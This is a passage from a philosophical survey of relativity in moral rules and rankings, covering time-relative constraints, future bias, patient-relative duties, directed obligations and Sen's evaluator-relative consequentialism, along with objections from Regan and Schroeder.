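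Another argument against time-relative rules is that they give a person conflicting aims at different times. Suppose that Sita obeys the time-relative rule today and keeps her promise to Chang. Tomorrow the same rule will give her the aim of keeping her promises to Ash and Bart, which she has made impossible by obeying it today. She follows the rule whenever she can, yet breaks more promises than she needed to. In *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*, Côté (2021) argues from consistency over time that people have a duty to violate a smaller number of rights now when this is necessary to prevent themselves from violating a larger number of rights, at least as stringent, later. Defenders of Johnson's view could reply that constraints were never supposed to minimise violations. People who accept constraints already accept the corresponding result between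 persons, since Belle will kill two people if the bystander does not kill a third.

### What a rule about the present leaves out

The everyday wording of a constraint, such as "do not break promises", doesn't settle which of these views is correct. In *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules*, Hammerton (2020) distinguishes four rules that this wording could express. All four forbid breaking a promise in order to stop other people from breaking theirs. They differ when Sylvia has made comparable promises to César, Asha and Beth, and can keep either the one to César or the other two. In one version, all three promises are due now. In the other, César's is due now and the others next week.

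| Rule | All three due now | César's due now, the others next week |
|---|---|---|
| Do not break promises | Wrong whatever she does | Wrong whatever she does |
| Do not break promises when you are able not to | No verdict | No verdict |
| Minimise your own promise-breaking | Break the promise to César | Break the promise to César |
| At each moment, minimise your promise-breaking at that moment | Break the promise to César | Keep the promise to César |

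The verdicts for the second rule assume that Sylvia counts as unable to keep her promises because she can't keep all three together. If she counts as able because she could keep each one individually, the second rule gives the same results as the first.

Hammerton objects that the first two rules are useless to Sylvia, who wants to know what to do. At least when all the promises are due now, the common-sense answer is that she should break one rather than two. A defender could add a rule for choosing between wrongs, but Hammerton considers several attempts to supply such advice and thinks none is satisfactory. If he is right, the serious dispute is between the last two rules, which disagree only when the promises fall due at different times.

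The time-relative rule in the last row has a gap. Suppose a person could act today to prevent herself from breaking a promise tomorrow, and nothing else is at stake. She clearly ought to do it, but a rule that concerns only the promises she is breaking at this moment does not require it. Nor does the rule forbid the bride to board a plane half an hour before her wedding, since at 11.30 she isn't yet breaking her promise to be there at midday. Anyone who accepts the time-relative rule therefore needs a second rule about future breaches. The second rule must give way to the first when the two conflict, because otherwise it would favour letting César down for the sake of Asha and Beth. So the time-relative view has to explain why present promises take priority over future ones, and saying that they are present only restates the view.

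The time-neutral rule seems to have a different fault, which is that it classifies Sylvia's act as right if she breaks her promise to César in order to keep two others. Hammerton replies that she may have done wrong earlier, by making promises that she could not keep together or by putting off the work. Those earlier acts are already wrong under the rule to minimise her own promise-breaking. He compares her to someone who sets up a computer program to steal from a bank account and cannot turn it off afterwards. The wrong seems to happen when the thief sets up the program, not when the money moves. Further blame on the day also seems out of place if Sylvia has admitted in advance that she will have to let César down, apologised, made amends and been forgiven. This reply is plausible for promises but less so for killing. It would sound strange to say that Raskolnikov does nothing wrong in killing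 today because his wrongdoing lay in whatever caused his mind to deteriorate.

### The trapped miners

All the time-relative rules so far have also been agent-relative. John Broome's example of trapped miners gives a rule that is time-relative but not agent-relative. Whenever miners are trapped underground, everyone must do whatever will give them the best chance of rescue, even if this uses up resources that would save more miners in future accidents. The rule gives everybody the same aim at any one time, but the aim changes over time. This week it is to save the miners trapped this week, and next month it will be to save other people. In canonical form the rule is "x must at t bring it about, to the greatest degree x can, that [the miners trapped at t are saved]", where the brackets contain t but not x.

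A rule can favour present victims without being time-relative. Suppose a mining company wants trapped miners to get immediate help as often as possible. It might hold back some equipment today so that it can launch prompt rescues after the next three accidents. Its aim is time-neutral, although its policy is about helping people while they are trapped. Broome's rule forbids holding the equipment back. The difference between Broome's rule and the company's aim is like the difference between caring for one's own children and trying to ensure that parents in general care for theirs.

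The miners complete the four combinations of agent and time. Hammerton's examples are:

| | Time-neutral | Time-relative |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent-neutral** | Classical utilitarianism's rule to maximise total net pleasure | Broome's rule about trapped miners |
| **Agent-relative** | A constraint on killing that permits a person to kill in order to prevent more killings of her own | The traditional constraint on killing, which forbids this too |

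Reasons can be relative to agents, to times, to both or to neither, so neither kind of relativity implies the other. Derek Parfit nevertheless thought that views with only one kind were unstable, because "I" and "now" should be treated alike.

Broome holds that time-relativity is more important than agent-relativity for understanding constraints. There is something to be said for this surprising view. Suppose an agent-neutral rule requires everyone, at each moment, to minimize killing at that moment as far as they can. In the case of Belle, the bystander can prevent her from killing her two victims only by killing the third person first. When he would act, his own killing is the only one in question, so the rule forbids it. Time-relativity alone therefore gives the verdict that philosophers usually explain by agent-relativity, but only because preventing something generally takes time. If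 the bystander could press a button that killed one person and, at the same instant, shielded two others from Belle's bullets, the rule would require him to press it, and people who believe in constraints would still say that he must not. The agent index is needed for that case, but in most real cases, where the preventive killing comes first, either index would be enough.

### Wanting pain to be over

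Constraints and the miners' rule single out the present moment. People also care whether something lies before or after it. In an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, a patient wakes up in hospital, where he has come for a safe but very painful operation. The surgeon cannot use an anaesthetic because the patient has to cooperate, and afterwards a drug makes patients forget the operation. The nurse can't remember which of two patients he is. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, or he will have a one-hour operation later today. In the patient's place, Parfit would be greatly relieved to learn that he had suffered for ten hours yesterday.

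Philosophers call this preference bias towards the future, or future bias. It is a preference for having more pain in one's life, provided that the pain is over, and it changes as the pain moves from the future to the past, even if nothing else about the pain changes. Suppose the long operation would be on Monday and the short one on Tuesday afternoon. On Sunday, when both possibilities are ahead of him, the patient hopes for the short one. On Tuesday morning he hopes he has already had the long one. By Wednesday, when any pain is in the past, he may again think the short one would have been better.

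Future bias passes the test for time-relativity, because the patient wants, at t, that [he suffers as little as possible after t], and t is in the brackets. In "x breaks no promise at t", the breach has to happen at the moment of evaluation, whereas the patient's wish concerns pain after that moment, whether it begins in an hour or in a year. Future bias also has less to do with action. The patient can still do something about this afternoon's operation but not about yesterday's, so the bias shows mainly in what he hopes and when he feels relieved.

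Hammerton notes that the preference seems to weaken when the pain is somebody else's. If he learned that a person he loved had either had a very painful operation yesterday or was about to have a moderately painful one, he would hope for the second. He infers that future bias applies only to prudential evaluations, which people make about their own lives. Parfit had a similar reaction when he imagined living in exile and hearing that his dying mother faced months of severe pain, then learning that she had already suffered those months and died. He did not think that he would be greatly relieved.

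Caspar Hare (2008), in *A Puzzle about Other-Directed Time-Bias*, argues that we cannot be very selective about when we are time-biased on other people's behalf. Suppose that a father is far away and hears that his daughter is one of Parfit's two patients. He hopes that she is the one with a single hour of pain to come, since she would then suffer less. He flies out to her, and at her bedside he hopes instead that her pain is over, even if it lasted ten hours. Both hopes seem natural, but he has learned nothing in the meantime about which would be worse for her. Being in the room may well explain why his feelings changed, but it is hard to see how it could justify a change in what he ought to want for her.

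Survey results suggest that people's attitudes only partly fit the pattern philosophers have usually assumed, in which people are biased toward the future about their own pleasures and pains but otherwise neutral about time. Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson (2008), in *A Wrinkle in Time*, asked people to imagine spending five hours entering data. Those who imagined doing the work a month from now thought they should be paid about twice as much as those who imagined having done it a month ago. The difference disappeared when the same people judged both, perhaps because they thought it irrational once they noticed it. Greene, Latham, Miller and Norton (2021), in *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias toward the Future*, tested the assumed pattern directly. They found future bias about people's own pleasures and pains, but not neutrality in all the other conditions, which included judgments about other people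 and about events that are good or bad for some reason other than how they feel.

If so, Hammerton's restriction of future bias to a person's own life oversimplifies what people prefer, though it could still be right about what they *should* prefer. The answer affects which of the four combinations the bias belongs to. A preference that one's own pain be past is relative to both the agent and the time, while a preference that everybody's pain be past would be relative only to the time.

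## Whether the person affected is an index

The father in Hare's example is concerned about his daughter's pain. She is what moral philosophers call the patient, the person or other being whom an act or event affects. In 2016 Hammerton argued that rules can be relative to patients as well as to agents and times. He withdrew the claim in 2020 because he had come to think that a fact about patients can make a moral difference without giving anyone a different aim.

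### One promise tonight, five tomorrow

Alfred has promised his colleague Marvin a report by tonight. He has also promised each of five other colleagues something by tomorrow, and each of these promises matters as much as the one to Marvin. He can keep his promise to Marvin or the other five, but not both. A time-relative constraint against breaking promises implies that he should write the report.

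Hammerton then supposes that all six promises are to Marvin. Many people who wanted Alfred to write the report will now think that he may leave it unwritten, or even that he should. Marvin would rather have five promises kept than one. He also can't complain that Alfred is sacrificing him for other people's benefit, since the benefit is his own. So the constraint seems to be time-relative when the promisees are different people and time-neutral when they are the same person.

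Friendship and theft provide similar cases. Supporting a friend today might cause resentment that makes it hard to support her later, and then it may be better to hold back. Or suppose Rudi has set up a scam that will take a hundred dollars from Suki's bank account five times over the next month. He can stop it only by stealing a hundred dollars from her now, which will set off a warning system. Many people would permit this theft, though they would not permit him to steal from Suki to prevent his own later thefts from five other people.

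Hammerton is less confident about promises that other people have made. Suppose that five other people will keep their promises to Marvin only if Alfred breaks his. Marvin would again be better off, but Alfred would have to break a promise he could have kept, and some will find it unfair to demand this of him. Hammerton claims only that a moral theory could contain rules that yield these judgments, not that any of them is correct. Someone else might hold that breaking a promise disrespects the institution of promising, whoever gains from it.

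The judgments might also have a simpler explanation, which Hammerton does not consider. A promisee can release a promisor. Hammerton mentions this power once, and sets it aside by supposing that the promisor can't reach the promisee. But Alfred can still guess what Marvin would say. If all six promises are to Marvin, he would very probably give up the report to get the other five things. If the other five things are for other people, Alfred has no right to assume that Marvin would give it up. One could test this explanation by supposing that Marvin wants the report tonight whatever happens to the rest. If it then seems wrong for Alfred to leave the report undone, our judgments depend on what Marvin would agree to, and it matters that he is the only promisee mainly because that makes his agreement easy to predict.

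### Two rules and an identity sign

It is tempting to say that the patient's identity is a switch that turns time-relativity on and off. Hammerton thinks that this is a little misleading, and that a theory with these verdicts contains two rules:

- **Same promisee:** Each agent must minimise her own promise-breaking to the same person.
- **Different promisees:** Each agent, at each moment, must not break a promise to one person to bring about less promise-breaking to others.

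A theory could contain either rule without the other, though Hammerton expects them to come in pairs. He called a rule patient-relative if its full statement contains an ineliminable reference to the numerical identity of a patient, that is, to whether patients are one and the same being. In the formal version of this test one looks inside the brackets for an identity sign, "=" or "≠". The rule about different promisees has one:

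(x)(t)(x must at t act such that [for every y and z, if y ≠ z, then x does not break a promise to y at t to keep more promises to z])

Hammerton's examples of the eight combinations of agent, time and patient are:

| Agent | Time | Patient | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Minimise promise-breaking in general |
| Neutral | Neutral | Relative | Minimise promise-breaking to the same patient |
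| Neutral | Relative | Neutral | Minimise promise-breaking at the present moment |
| Neutral | Relative | Relative | Minimise promise-breaking to the same patient at the present moment |
| Relative | Neutral | Neutral | Minimise your own promise-breaking |
| Relative | Neutral | Relative | Minimise your own promise-breaking to the same patient |
| Relative | Relative | Neutral | Never break a promise, whatever the future consequences |
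| Relative | Relative | Relative | Never break a promise to a patient, whatever the future consequences for that patient |

The rule never to break a promise, whatever the consequences, forbids everything that the rule in the last row forbids, so anyone who accepts it must accept the last rule too. According to Hammerton, no other combination entails another. A duty to minimise promise-breaking in general does not include a duty to minimise it towards each patient, and the two can conflict. Suppose that by breaking one promise to Marvin, Alfred could ensure that people keep two others to him, but would also cause people to break ten promises to others. The general rule requires Alfred to keep his promise, while the rule about the same patient requires him to break it.

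### Theories that might support such rules

Immanuel Kant's humanity formula requires us to treat people as ends in themselves and never as mere means. Kant's readers disagree about what this involves. Hammerton suggests a reading on which I treat someone as a mere means if I use her for a goal that is someone else's and not hers, and as an end if I use her for a goal of her own. On this reading, the formula forbids Alfred to drop Marvin's report for the sake of his other colleagues, but allows him to drop it for Marvin's sake. This holds only if dropping the report counts as using Marvin, which is as doubtful as it was for Joe's neighbour Mark.

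T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is another candidate. It counts an act as wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. If all the promises are to Marvin, nobody, including Marvin, has grounds to reject a principle that lets Alfred drop the report. If the other promises are to other people, Hammerton thinks Marvin could reasonably reject such a principle, because he would lose out and could say that Alfred had treated him unfairly.

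Contractualism gives good support to the rule about the same promisee but much less to the rule about different promisees. Kumar (2020), reviewing R. Jay Wallace's *The Moral Nexus*, explains that contractualists compare the most serious objection any one person has to permitting a kind of act with the most serious objection any one person has to prohibiting it. Marvin objects to losing his report, but each of the five colleagues has an equally serious objection to losing what Alfred promised them. The objections tie unless Marvin's gains weight from his earlier deadline, and defenders and opponents of time-relative constraints disagree about whether it does.

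Many philosophers also think we may add up benefits and harms within one life but not across lives. It is rational for a person to accept a painful treatment for the sake of her later health. It also seems permissible for others to harm her similarly for her own greater good, but not for the greater good of others. Hammerton states this as a principle about welfare, which yields both of his verdicts about Alfred.

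Whether patients are the same person can also matter to rules that are not about welfare. Suppose the authorities must let one guilty person escape punishment now in order to punish several others later. Some retributivists would refuse this trade but accept it if one offender had committed all the crimes. Similarly, some deontologists would toss a coin to decide between saving one stranger and saving five, so that everyone has an equal chance. Applied to promises, this policy would have Alfred toss a coin between Marvin and his five colleagues. If all the promises were to Marvin, these deontologists would typically tell Alfred to break as few as possible. They agree with Hammerton's imagined theorist that the number of promisees matters, but not that the present promise comes first when there are several promisees.

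### The retraction

In *Relativized Rankings*, Hammerton says that it was a mistake to describe all this as a kind of relativity. Aims can vary with the position of the agent or the time, but there is no corresponding position for patients. Once we know that Alfred is the agent and the time is this evening, the rule about different promisees gives him a definite aim, without his having to pick a promisee's standpoint from which to read it.

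Rankings of outcomes show the same thing. Alfred, Marvin and a stranger can all take account of the fact that tomorrow's promises are to Marvin, and it affects everyone's ranking in the same way. By contrast, the fact that Alfred would be the one to break a promise may affect how *he* should rank the outcomes without affecting how the stranger should. (Marvin might do some ranking himself, but he would then be in the position of an evaluator.)

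Hammerton coins the term "identity difference-making" for what happens in Alfred's case. It often accompanies relativity, but each can occur without the other. Under the rule that everyone must see to it that whoever makes a mess cleans it up, it matters a great deal whether the person cleaning is the person who made the mess, yet everybody has the same aim. The preference that one's pain be over is time-relative but does not require that two times be identical.

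In the formula with the identity sign, the patient variables fail the test in the general definition because "for every y and z" is inside the brackets. In his 2017 thesis, Hammerton still listed the three distinctions as one family, although only two of them fit the definition by outer quantifiers.

The identity sign is unreliable even as a test for identity difference-making, though Hammerton does not give this as a reason for his change of mind. It can appear in rules that are not specifically about patients. For example, "Everyone must ensure that at least two people guard the reactor" needs a "≠" to say that the guards are different people. The sign can also be missing from rules that the test is supposed to pick out. The rule about the same promisee comes down to "x must at t bring it about, to the greatest degree x can, that [for every y, there is minimal promise-breaking by x to y]".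 The repeated y makes an identity sign unnecessary, so the formal test classifies this rule as patient-neutral.

The eight examples are still eight different rules after the retraction. The first two columns of the table record how a rule's aims vary, while the third records something about the content of those aims. The retraction also does not affect Hammerton's use of Alfred's case to argue against Parfit's view that a theory must treat agents and times alike, since the rule about the same promisee is still agent-relative and time-neutral.

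### Duties to a particular person

The canonical form has outer places for an agent and a time but none for a patient, so patients appear only inside the brackets. Some philosophers think that many duties have a form with a place for the patient. Michael Thompson, in *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, contrasts "X has a duty to do A", which he calls monadic, with "X has a duty to Y to do A", which he calls bipolar. If you kill Sylvia to give her organs to five transplant patients, you wrong *her* as well as doing wrong, and she had a right against you that you not do it.

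A sentence about a duty can mention a second person without being bipolar. Thompson imagines that you ask me an unjustly intrusive question and I answer with a lie. I may have acted shamefully, but I do not seem to have wronged you. "I did wrong in that I lied to you" mentions you only in describing what I did, not as the person to whom I had the duty. In the canonical form, "you" is inside the brackets here, whereas Sylvia's name belongs outside, next to "must".

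Wallace takes a similar view of morality in general. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight The Moral Nexus* (2019), he describes two friends linked by an obligation that one owes the other and a matching claim that the other holds. He thinks that morality between persons consists of such links, and that they also exist between strangers. According to Kumar, Wallace treats the link as basic and denies that anyone can define it in other terms. The link also explains why moral duties are agent-relative. A claim is always one particular person's claim against another, so someone who breaks a promise to urge other people to keep theirs has disregarded the promisee's claim.

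If Thompson or Wallace is right, one can argue that the patient is an index after all. Neither of them draws this conclusion, and Hammerton does not discuss directed duties when he makes his retraction, but the general definition seems to imply it. Give the canonical form a place for the patient:

For all agents x, patients y and times t, x owes it to y at t to {verb} that [...]

The duty to keep promises then becomes "x owes it to y at t to act such that [x breaks no promise to y at t]". The y in the brackets is now bound by a quantifier outside them. If y is Marvin, Alfred's aim is to break no promise to Marvin, and if y is his colleague Dora, his aim is to break none to Dora. We can't eliminate this y, because if the brackets read "x breaks no promise to anyone at t", Dora would have a claim that Alfred keep his promises to Marvin, which she doesn't have.

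The definition doesn't count every directed duty as patient-relative. Wallace thinks that rich people owe help to people in need. As Kumar explains Wallace's view, each needy person can demand that a given rich person contribute his fair share to a joint effort, not that he help *her*. The brackets contain "x contributes x's fair share", with no y, so the rich person owes the same thing to every claimant, and the duty is agent-relative but patient-neutral.

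Logicians already use operators with a place for the patient. *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It* (Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik 2026) aims to state precisely what different theories of privacy require of people and algorithms. Its formula Oₐ→ᵦφ means that agent a has a duty towards b that φ should be the case. For each ordered pair of agents, the model contains a separate relation that picks out the possible worlds in which a does everything he owes to b. In this system, a person can't owe the same claimant both φ and not-φ, but he can owe φ to one person and not-φ to another. So a requirement can vary with the patient without contradiction, though this does not show that any moral requirement has that form.

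A defender of the retraction can reply that the new form is unnecessary. "x must at t act such that [for every y, x breaks no promise to y at t]" requires exactly the same behaviour of Alfred, with y again bound by a quantifier inside the brackets. But this formula omits the fact that Marvin in particular has a claim to the report. The defender must hold that this is a further fact, perhaps about who may complain, and not part of the requirement itself. Thompson thinks that leaving it out misdescribes the duty. He cites an objection that A. I. Melden and Scanlon made to John Rawls's theory of promising. They argued that by basing the duty on a useful social practice, Rawls gives everyone who takes part in the practice the same complaint against a promise-breaker, and so fails to single out the promisee.

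The dispute also depends on what "owes" means. De Kenessey (2024), in *Two concepts of directed obligation*, argues that the word covers two relations. In the *constraint* relation, your right gives me an agent-relative reason to do something, which you can usually waive. In the *accountability* relation, you are in a position to demand that I do it, to resent me if I don't and to decide whether to forgive me. The two usually occur together, but not always. Suppose I promised you comments on a draft by Friday, and on Friday I have to rush my child to hospital. I still owe you an explanation and some compensation, because I have gone against your right, but it would not be fitting for you to resent me. Someone who wants a patient index for aims needs the constraint relation, because that relation supplies reasons for acting. If "owes it to Marvin" means only that Marvin may resent Alfred,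 then a change of patient changes who may blame Alfred but not Alfred's aim.

Even if directed duties can't be rewritten, patients differ from agents and times in two ways. The first is that some rules may have no patient. Any rule can take an "at t" without changing its meaning, but not every rule can take an "owes it to y". Thompson's lie, for example, wrongs nobody. Kumar mentions a woman who could greatly reduce the risk that her child will have serious impairments by taking a safe, free drug for six months before she conceives. If she waits, she will have a different child, so it is hard to see how she could wrong the child she actually has by not waiting. Wallace thinks that somebody has a claim even in such cases. Anyone who wants the patient to be an index of moral rules in general has to agree with him, whereas Thompson's more modest view makes the patient an index only of duties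 of justice.

The other difference is that a person deciding what to do is always one agent at one time, but may owe things to many people. If the colleagues are six different people, Alfred has six aims this evening, one for each, and he can't achieve them all. The directed form does not determine which he should give up. To reach a verdict, a theory needs a further rule for combining what he owes to different people, and that rule will give him a single aim that doesn't vary with the patient. The retraction seems right on this point, since the patient may be an index of what Alfred owes, but not of what he ought to do, all things considered. The directed form could still help explain the case that led Hammerton to propose patient-relativity. When all six promises are to Marvin, they belong to one relation, and Alfred can ask what would best respect Marvin's claims taken together. When they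 are to six people, each has a separate claim, and none has to accept a loss because someone else will gain.

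## Relativity to the evaluator

Besides having a claim against Alfred, Marvin can judge how bad it would be for the report to be late. In doing so he is an evaluator, someone who ranks outcomes as better or worse. Amartya Sen proposed in "Rights and Agency" (1982) that the correct ranking may differ from one evaluator to another. This was a new kind of consequentialism, the family of theories on which an act's rightness depends on how good its outcome is. According to Hammerton, earlier consequentialists had all assumed that one ranking was correct for everybody.

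### Doing an act and permitting it

Sen distinguishes three ways in which permissions can depend on people. Take an act and two people, i and j. A morality is neutral in all three ways if these conditions hold for every such pair:

- Doer neutrality: i may do the act if and only if i may permit j to do it.
- Viewer neutrality: i may do the act if and only if j may permit i to do it.
- Self-evaluation neutrality: i may do the act if and only if j may do it.

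A morality is doer-relative, viewer-relative or self-evaluation-relative when the corresponding condition fails. Suppose Nagel's driver must not twist the child's arm but may let a passer-by do it, since he need not give up the car keys to stop somebody else's wrongdoing, and suppose the same holds for the passer-by. Then neither may do the act, but each may permit the other to do it.

Suppose Jones has a son, Tommy, and Smith has a son, John, and each father must bring about his own son's rescue, whoever carries it out. Jones may save Tommy instead of John, and may let Smith save Tommy instead of John. Smith may not save Tommy instead of John, or let Jones do so. Finally, a surgeon may open a patient's abdomen but a barber may not, and both may let the surgeon operate but not the barber.

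| Act | Doer-relative | Viewer-relative | Self-evaluation-relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisting the child's arm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Saving Tommy instead of John | No | Yes | Yes |
| Opening the patient's abdomen | Yes | No | Yes |

No kind of relativity in the table entails any other particular kind, but none occurs alone. Suppose doer neutrality and viewer neutrality both hold. If i may do the act, then by doer neutrality i may permit j to do it, and so by viewer neutrality j may do it. Self-evaluation neutrality therefore holds too. Similar reasoning shows that any two of the conditions entail the third, so no condition fails alone. Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, credits Sen with this result for the evaluator's case.

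These relativities appear only when one describes acts neutrally. If the act is described as "saving one's own son" instead of "saving Tommy", Jones and Smith may both do it. Regan uses this point to defend Sen against the charge that such a morality treats like cases differently. But he adds that the formal definitions would also allow a theory on which Jones must value wilderness and Smith must value energy-intensive industry, though nothing about the two men explains the difference. Sen answers that evaluations differ only as far as people's positions do.

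### Othello and Mount Everest

Sen suggests that permissions vary with the viewer because the goodness of outcomes does. The state of affairs in which Othello has murdered Desdemona is worse from Othello's position than from a spectator's, because Othello is responsible for it. Sen compares such judgments to judgments about a view. Mount Everest may be beautiful from five miles to the south but not from five miles to the east, and both judgments may be objective.

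Regan accepts what Sen says about Everest but finds the comparison unhelpful. The two observers of the mountain judge differently because different patterns of light reach them. When Tommy breaks his leg, Jones thinks it a terrible thing and Smith thinks it a pity, but nothing in this case corresponds to the patterns of light. Jones may think of it as his son's leg and Smith as a stranger's, but these are two descriptions of one leg, whereas the mountain really does look different from the two places. The objection weakens the analogy but, as Regan admits, does not show that relative goodness is incoherent.

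Consequentialists want to explain why acts are right by how good their outcomes are. Regan's main objection is that "good from Jones's point of view" can't do this on any of the readings he considers. Suppose the phrase allows Jones to call the outcome good without qualification. When Smith rightly saves John, Jones must then say that Smith acted rightly but produced the worse outcome, and Jones can't explain why the act was right by an evaluation that he rejects. If the phrase means only "what Jones is required to bring about", it doesn't explain why he is required to do so.

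Regan thinks Sen intends the reading that follows the Everest model. On this reading, Jones can accept that Tommy's injury is terrible from a father's position and less bad from a stranger's. But then both evaluations are equally correct, and Regan asks why Jones should act on the father's. If Jones answers "Because I am his father", he identifies his position without explaining why he should act on the evaluation made from it.

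Sen replied the same year, in a passage that Thomas (1997) quotes in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*. Sen argues that one of the roles to which an evaluation might be relative is the agent's own, and that this "closes" the system and determines what she should do. The rule "visit your own mother" works similarly, since each person knows which mother to visit without an argument against visiting Smith's. Sen's reply shows how an evaluator-relative theory can give everyone definite instructions, but not why a theory should have this form. Regan's question does not arise for a theory with a single ranking. Still, Regan allows that it may be too much to demand an answer, and he regards this argument as his weakest.

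He also thinks such a theory would have bad effects in practice. Suppose Jones can benefit either boy and asks Smith which one to choose. Jones ought to benefit Tommy, but the best outcome relative to Smith will come about if Smith tells him to benefit John. So the theory requires Smith to recommend an act that the theory itself counts as wrong. Hammerton replies that a consequentialist can say that a person's manipulating others into acting wrongly ranks very low relative to that person, and notes that Sen seems to have said something like this in 1983. Regan had dismissed a related proposal, that Smith should value Jones's acting rightly, as too gimmicky. Hammerton's version is less open to that charge because common sense forbids people to induce others to do wrong.

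Regan's other practical objection is that each father might have to choose between benefiting his own son and giving the other's son a greater benefit. If both favour their own sons, both boys end up worse off than if each father had favoured the other's. This is a real difficulty, but it arises for any morality with special duties to one's children, whether or not it ranks outcomes.

### What "better relative to me" means

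Regan says the closest he can come to understanding Sen's idea is that Jones ought to care more than Smith does about Tommy's leg, which seems to him a different idea. Later philosophers have used something very like this second idea to define relative value. Cullity (2015), in *Neutral and Relative Value*, describes two young people who apply for different, equally good jobs and both succeed. The parent of one can see that the other's success is also good, but it is fitting for the parent to celebrate their own daughter's success more.

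Cullity proposes that something is good relative to a person if it is fitting for her to respond to it favourably, and that one outcome is better relative to her than another if it is fitting for her to prefer it. English expresses this relation of fittingness with endings like those of "praiseworthy" and "desirable". Whether a response is fitting can depend on who responds. For example, a plate of oysters is desirable for somebody who will enjoy it but not for somebody who won't.

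Being good relative to a person differs from being good for her, as in the case where Azra could save her own life by killing. It also differs from being good in her opinion. If depression leaves the parent unmoved, the success is no longer good in the parent's opinion, but it is still worth celebrating. The definition also explains why an evaluator could be wrong about what is better relative to herself.

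The parents in Cullity's example are not doing anything about the jobs, so it would be misleading to call this agent-relative value. Hammerton makes the point with a child of about three, who may not yet be a moral agent. She could still be right to rank her mother's drowning as worse than a stranger's, though nobody would say she had a duty to save either of them. A rule needs an index for agents because it directs someone to act, whereas a ranking needs only an index for beings who can have preferences. A person deciding what to do is both the agent and the evaluator, so discussions of constraints rarely need to separate them.

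### Rankings, verdicts and relativism

When Smith saves John, the outcome is worse relative to Jones than if Smith had saved Tommy. Hammerton insists that Jones must still recognise that Smith acted rightly, since the rightness of an act depends on the ranking relative to the person who performs it. The verdict on Smith's act is therefore the same for every evaluator, although the ranking of outcomes varies. Jones does not contradict himself, as he would on the first of Regan's readings, because he says only that the outcome is worse relative to his own position.

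Sen's viewer relativity is consistent with this. Whether Jones may save Tommy and whether Smith may permit it are questions about different men's acts, and everybody can give the same answer to each. Cullity shows why combining consequentialism with constraints requires more than one ranking. Suppose a woman can prevent the torture of B and C only by torturing A, and a bystander can stop her. Many people think she must not torture A, but also that the bystander should not stop her at the cost of two other tortures. A consequentialist with a single ranking could forbid her act by treating torture to prevent two tortures as more than twice as bad as ordinary torture. But then it would be better if the bystander stopped her. With relative rankings, it can be fitting for her to prefer the outcome in which she does not torture, and for the bystander to prefer the one with fewer tortures.

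On an evaluator-relative theory, the truth of a verdict does not vary with the judge, as it does on moral relativism. Nor can someone make an outcome better relative to himself by approving of it, since his position is a fact about him. In his 1984 Dewey Lectures, Sen says that evaluations can depend on position and still satisfy "authorship invariance", which means that it should not matter who makes a judgment, provided that the judgment concerns the same position. He therefore thinks that their dependence on position is consistent with the objectivity of moral values.

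Thomas accepts this contrast but thinks that Sen put the relativity in the wrong place. He starts from Herman Melville's story of Captain Vere, who condemns the innocent Billy Budd to death. The philosopher Peter Winch thought that he himself could not have done what Vere did, but that Vere had in a sense acted rightly. Thomas explains this apparent relativism by arguing that the values in such a situation are the same for everyone, while reasons differ between a person who would carry out the act and a person who is only looking on. Anyone could occupy either position, so the difference does not come from Vere's character. This view has the advantage of keeping the ordinary sense of "worse", but it doesn't give consequentialists what they wanted from Sen, a way to explain constraints by the value of outcomes.

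### Indexed rankings that agree

Rankings can be relative to evaluators without differing between them. Hammerton illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Michael Smith. Suppose that judging one outcome better than another means judging that one would prefer it if one's preferences were fully informed, coherent and unified. Every such judgment is relative to the person who makes it, because it is about what that person would prefer. Yet the idealised preferences of all possible agents might converge, and then a single ranking would be correct for everybody.

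Hammerton therefore calls a theory of value agent-relative in the weak sense if its rankings are indexed to agents, and in the strong sense if, in addition, different rankings are correct relative to different agents. A theory can be weakly relative without being strongly relative. Sen made a similar point in his reply to Regan, where he said that a state of affairs could happen to be good from every position and its goodness would still be positional.

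Indexing a ranking to an evaluator doesn't by itself give people different preferences, just as beginning every rule with "for all agents x" doesn't give them different aims. Constraints require strong relativity, in which people's rankings differ. If everyone had the same ranking, anyone who may not kill to prevent two killings would also have to stop others from killing for that purpose.

### Schroeder's objection

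Douglas Portmore defended evaluator-relative consequentialism partly on the ground that it preserves the compelling idea that people may always bring about the best available outcome. Schroeder (2006), in *Not So Promising After All*, argued that the theory does not preserve this idea. For example, if "best" always means best relative to the speaker, then when Jones says that Smith may always do what is best, he is saying that Smith may let John drown to save Tommy, which is false on Portmore's own view.

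A defender can avoid this by saying that each person may do what is best relative to *herself*. Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, asks what that phrase means. His argument has these steps:

1. People find consequentialism attractive because they find it hard to see how doing what is best could be wrong.
2. A theory about what is "best relative to" each agent inherits this attraction only if the phrase is suitably related to what people already mean by "good" and "better".
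3. The formal device of giving each agent a ranking does not say what the rankings mean.
4. If "good relative to" is a purely theoretical term, like "electron", its meaning comes from its role in the theory, and another label would serve as well. One might as well tell people to bring about what is most "orange relative to" them.
5. Nobody finds that instruction compelling.
6. If the phrase has an ordinary meaning, it isn't "good for". Special duties can require a parent to make sacrifices that are worse for her.
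7. Defenders of relative value have not identified any other ordinary meaning that would do.

Schroeder concludes that defenders of relative rankings have not justified their claim to consequentialism's attractions. He doesn't deny that such rankings can accommodate constraints, and he doesn't object to theoretical terms in general. Physicists have good reasons to believe in electrons, but those reasons don't depend on the word "electron" having already appealed to people.

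The first reply to step 7 appeals to ordinary speech. Hammerton imagines a parent who, during a flood, rescues two random children instead of her own. Someone might say she should have recognised that her child's drowning was worse from her position as a parent. Such a remark is weak evidence on its own, because the speaker may only mean that the parent should have cared more. Hammerton attributes more sophisticated versions of the reply to James Dreier and Cullity. Cullity concedes that English has no phrase for relative value, and relies instead on words like "desirable", which express a relation that can vary with the person.

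The definition in terms of fitting preferences therefore looks like the best answer, but Schroeder saw a problem with it. If all value is a matter of what it is fitting for somebody to prefer, then apparently an outcome can be neutrally better only if it is better relative to everyone. But a constraint is supposed to forbid an act even though its outcome would be neutrally better. That outcome would have to be both better and worse relative to the agent, which is a contradiction.

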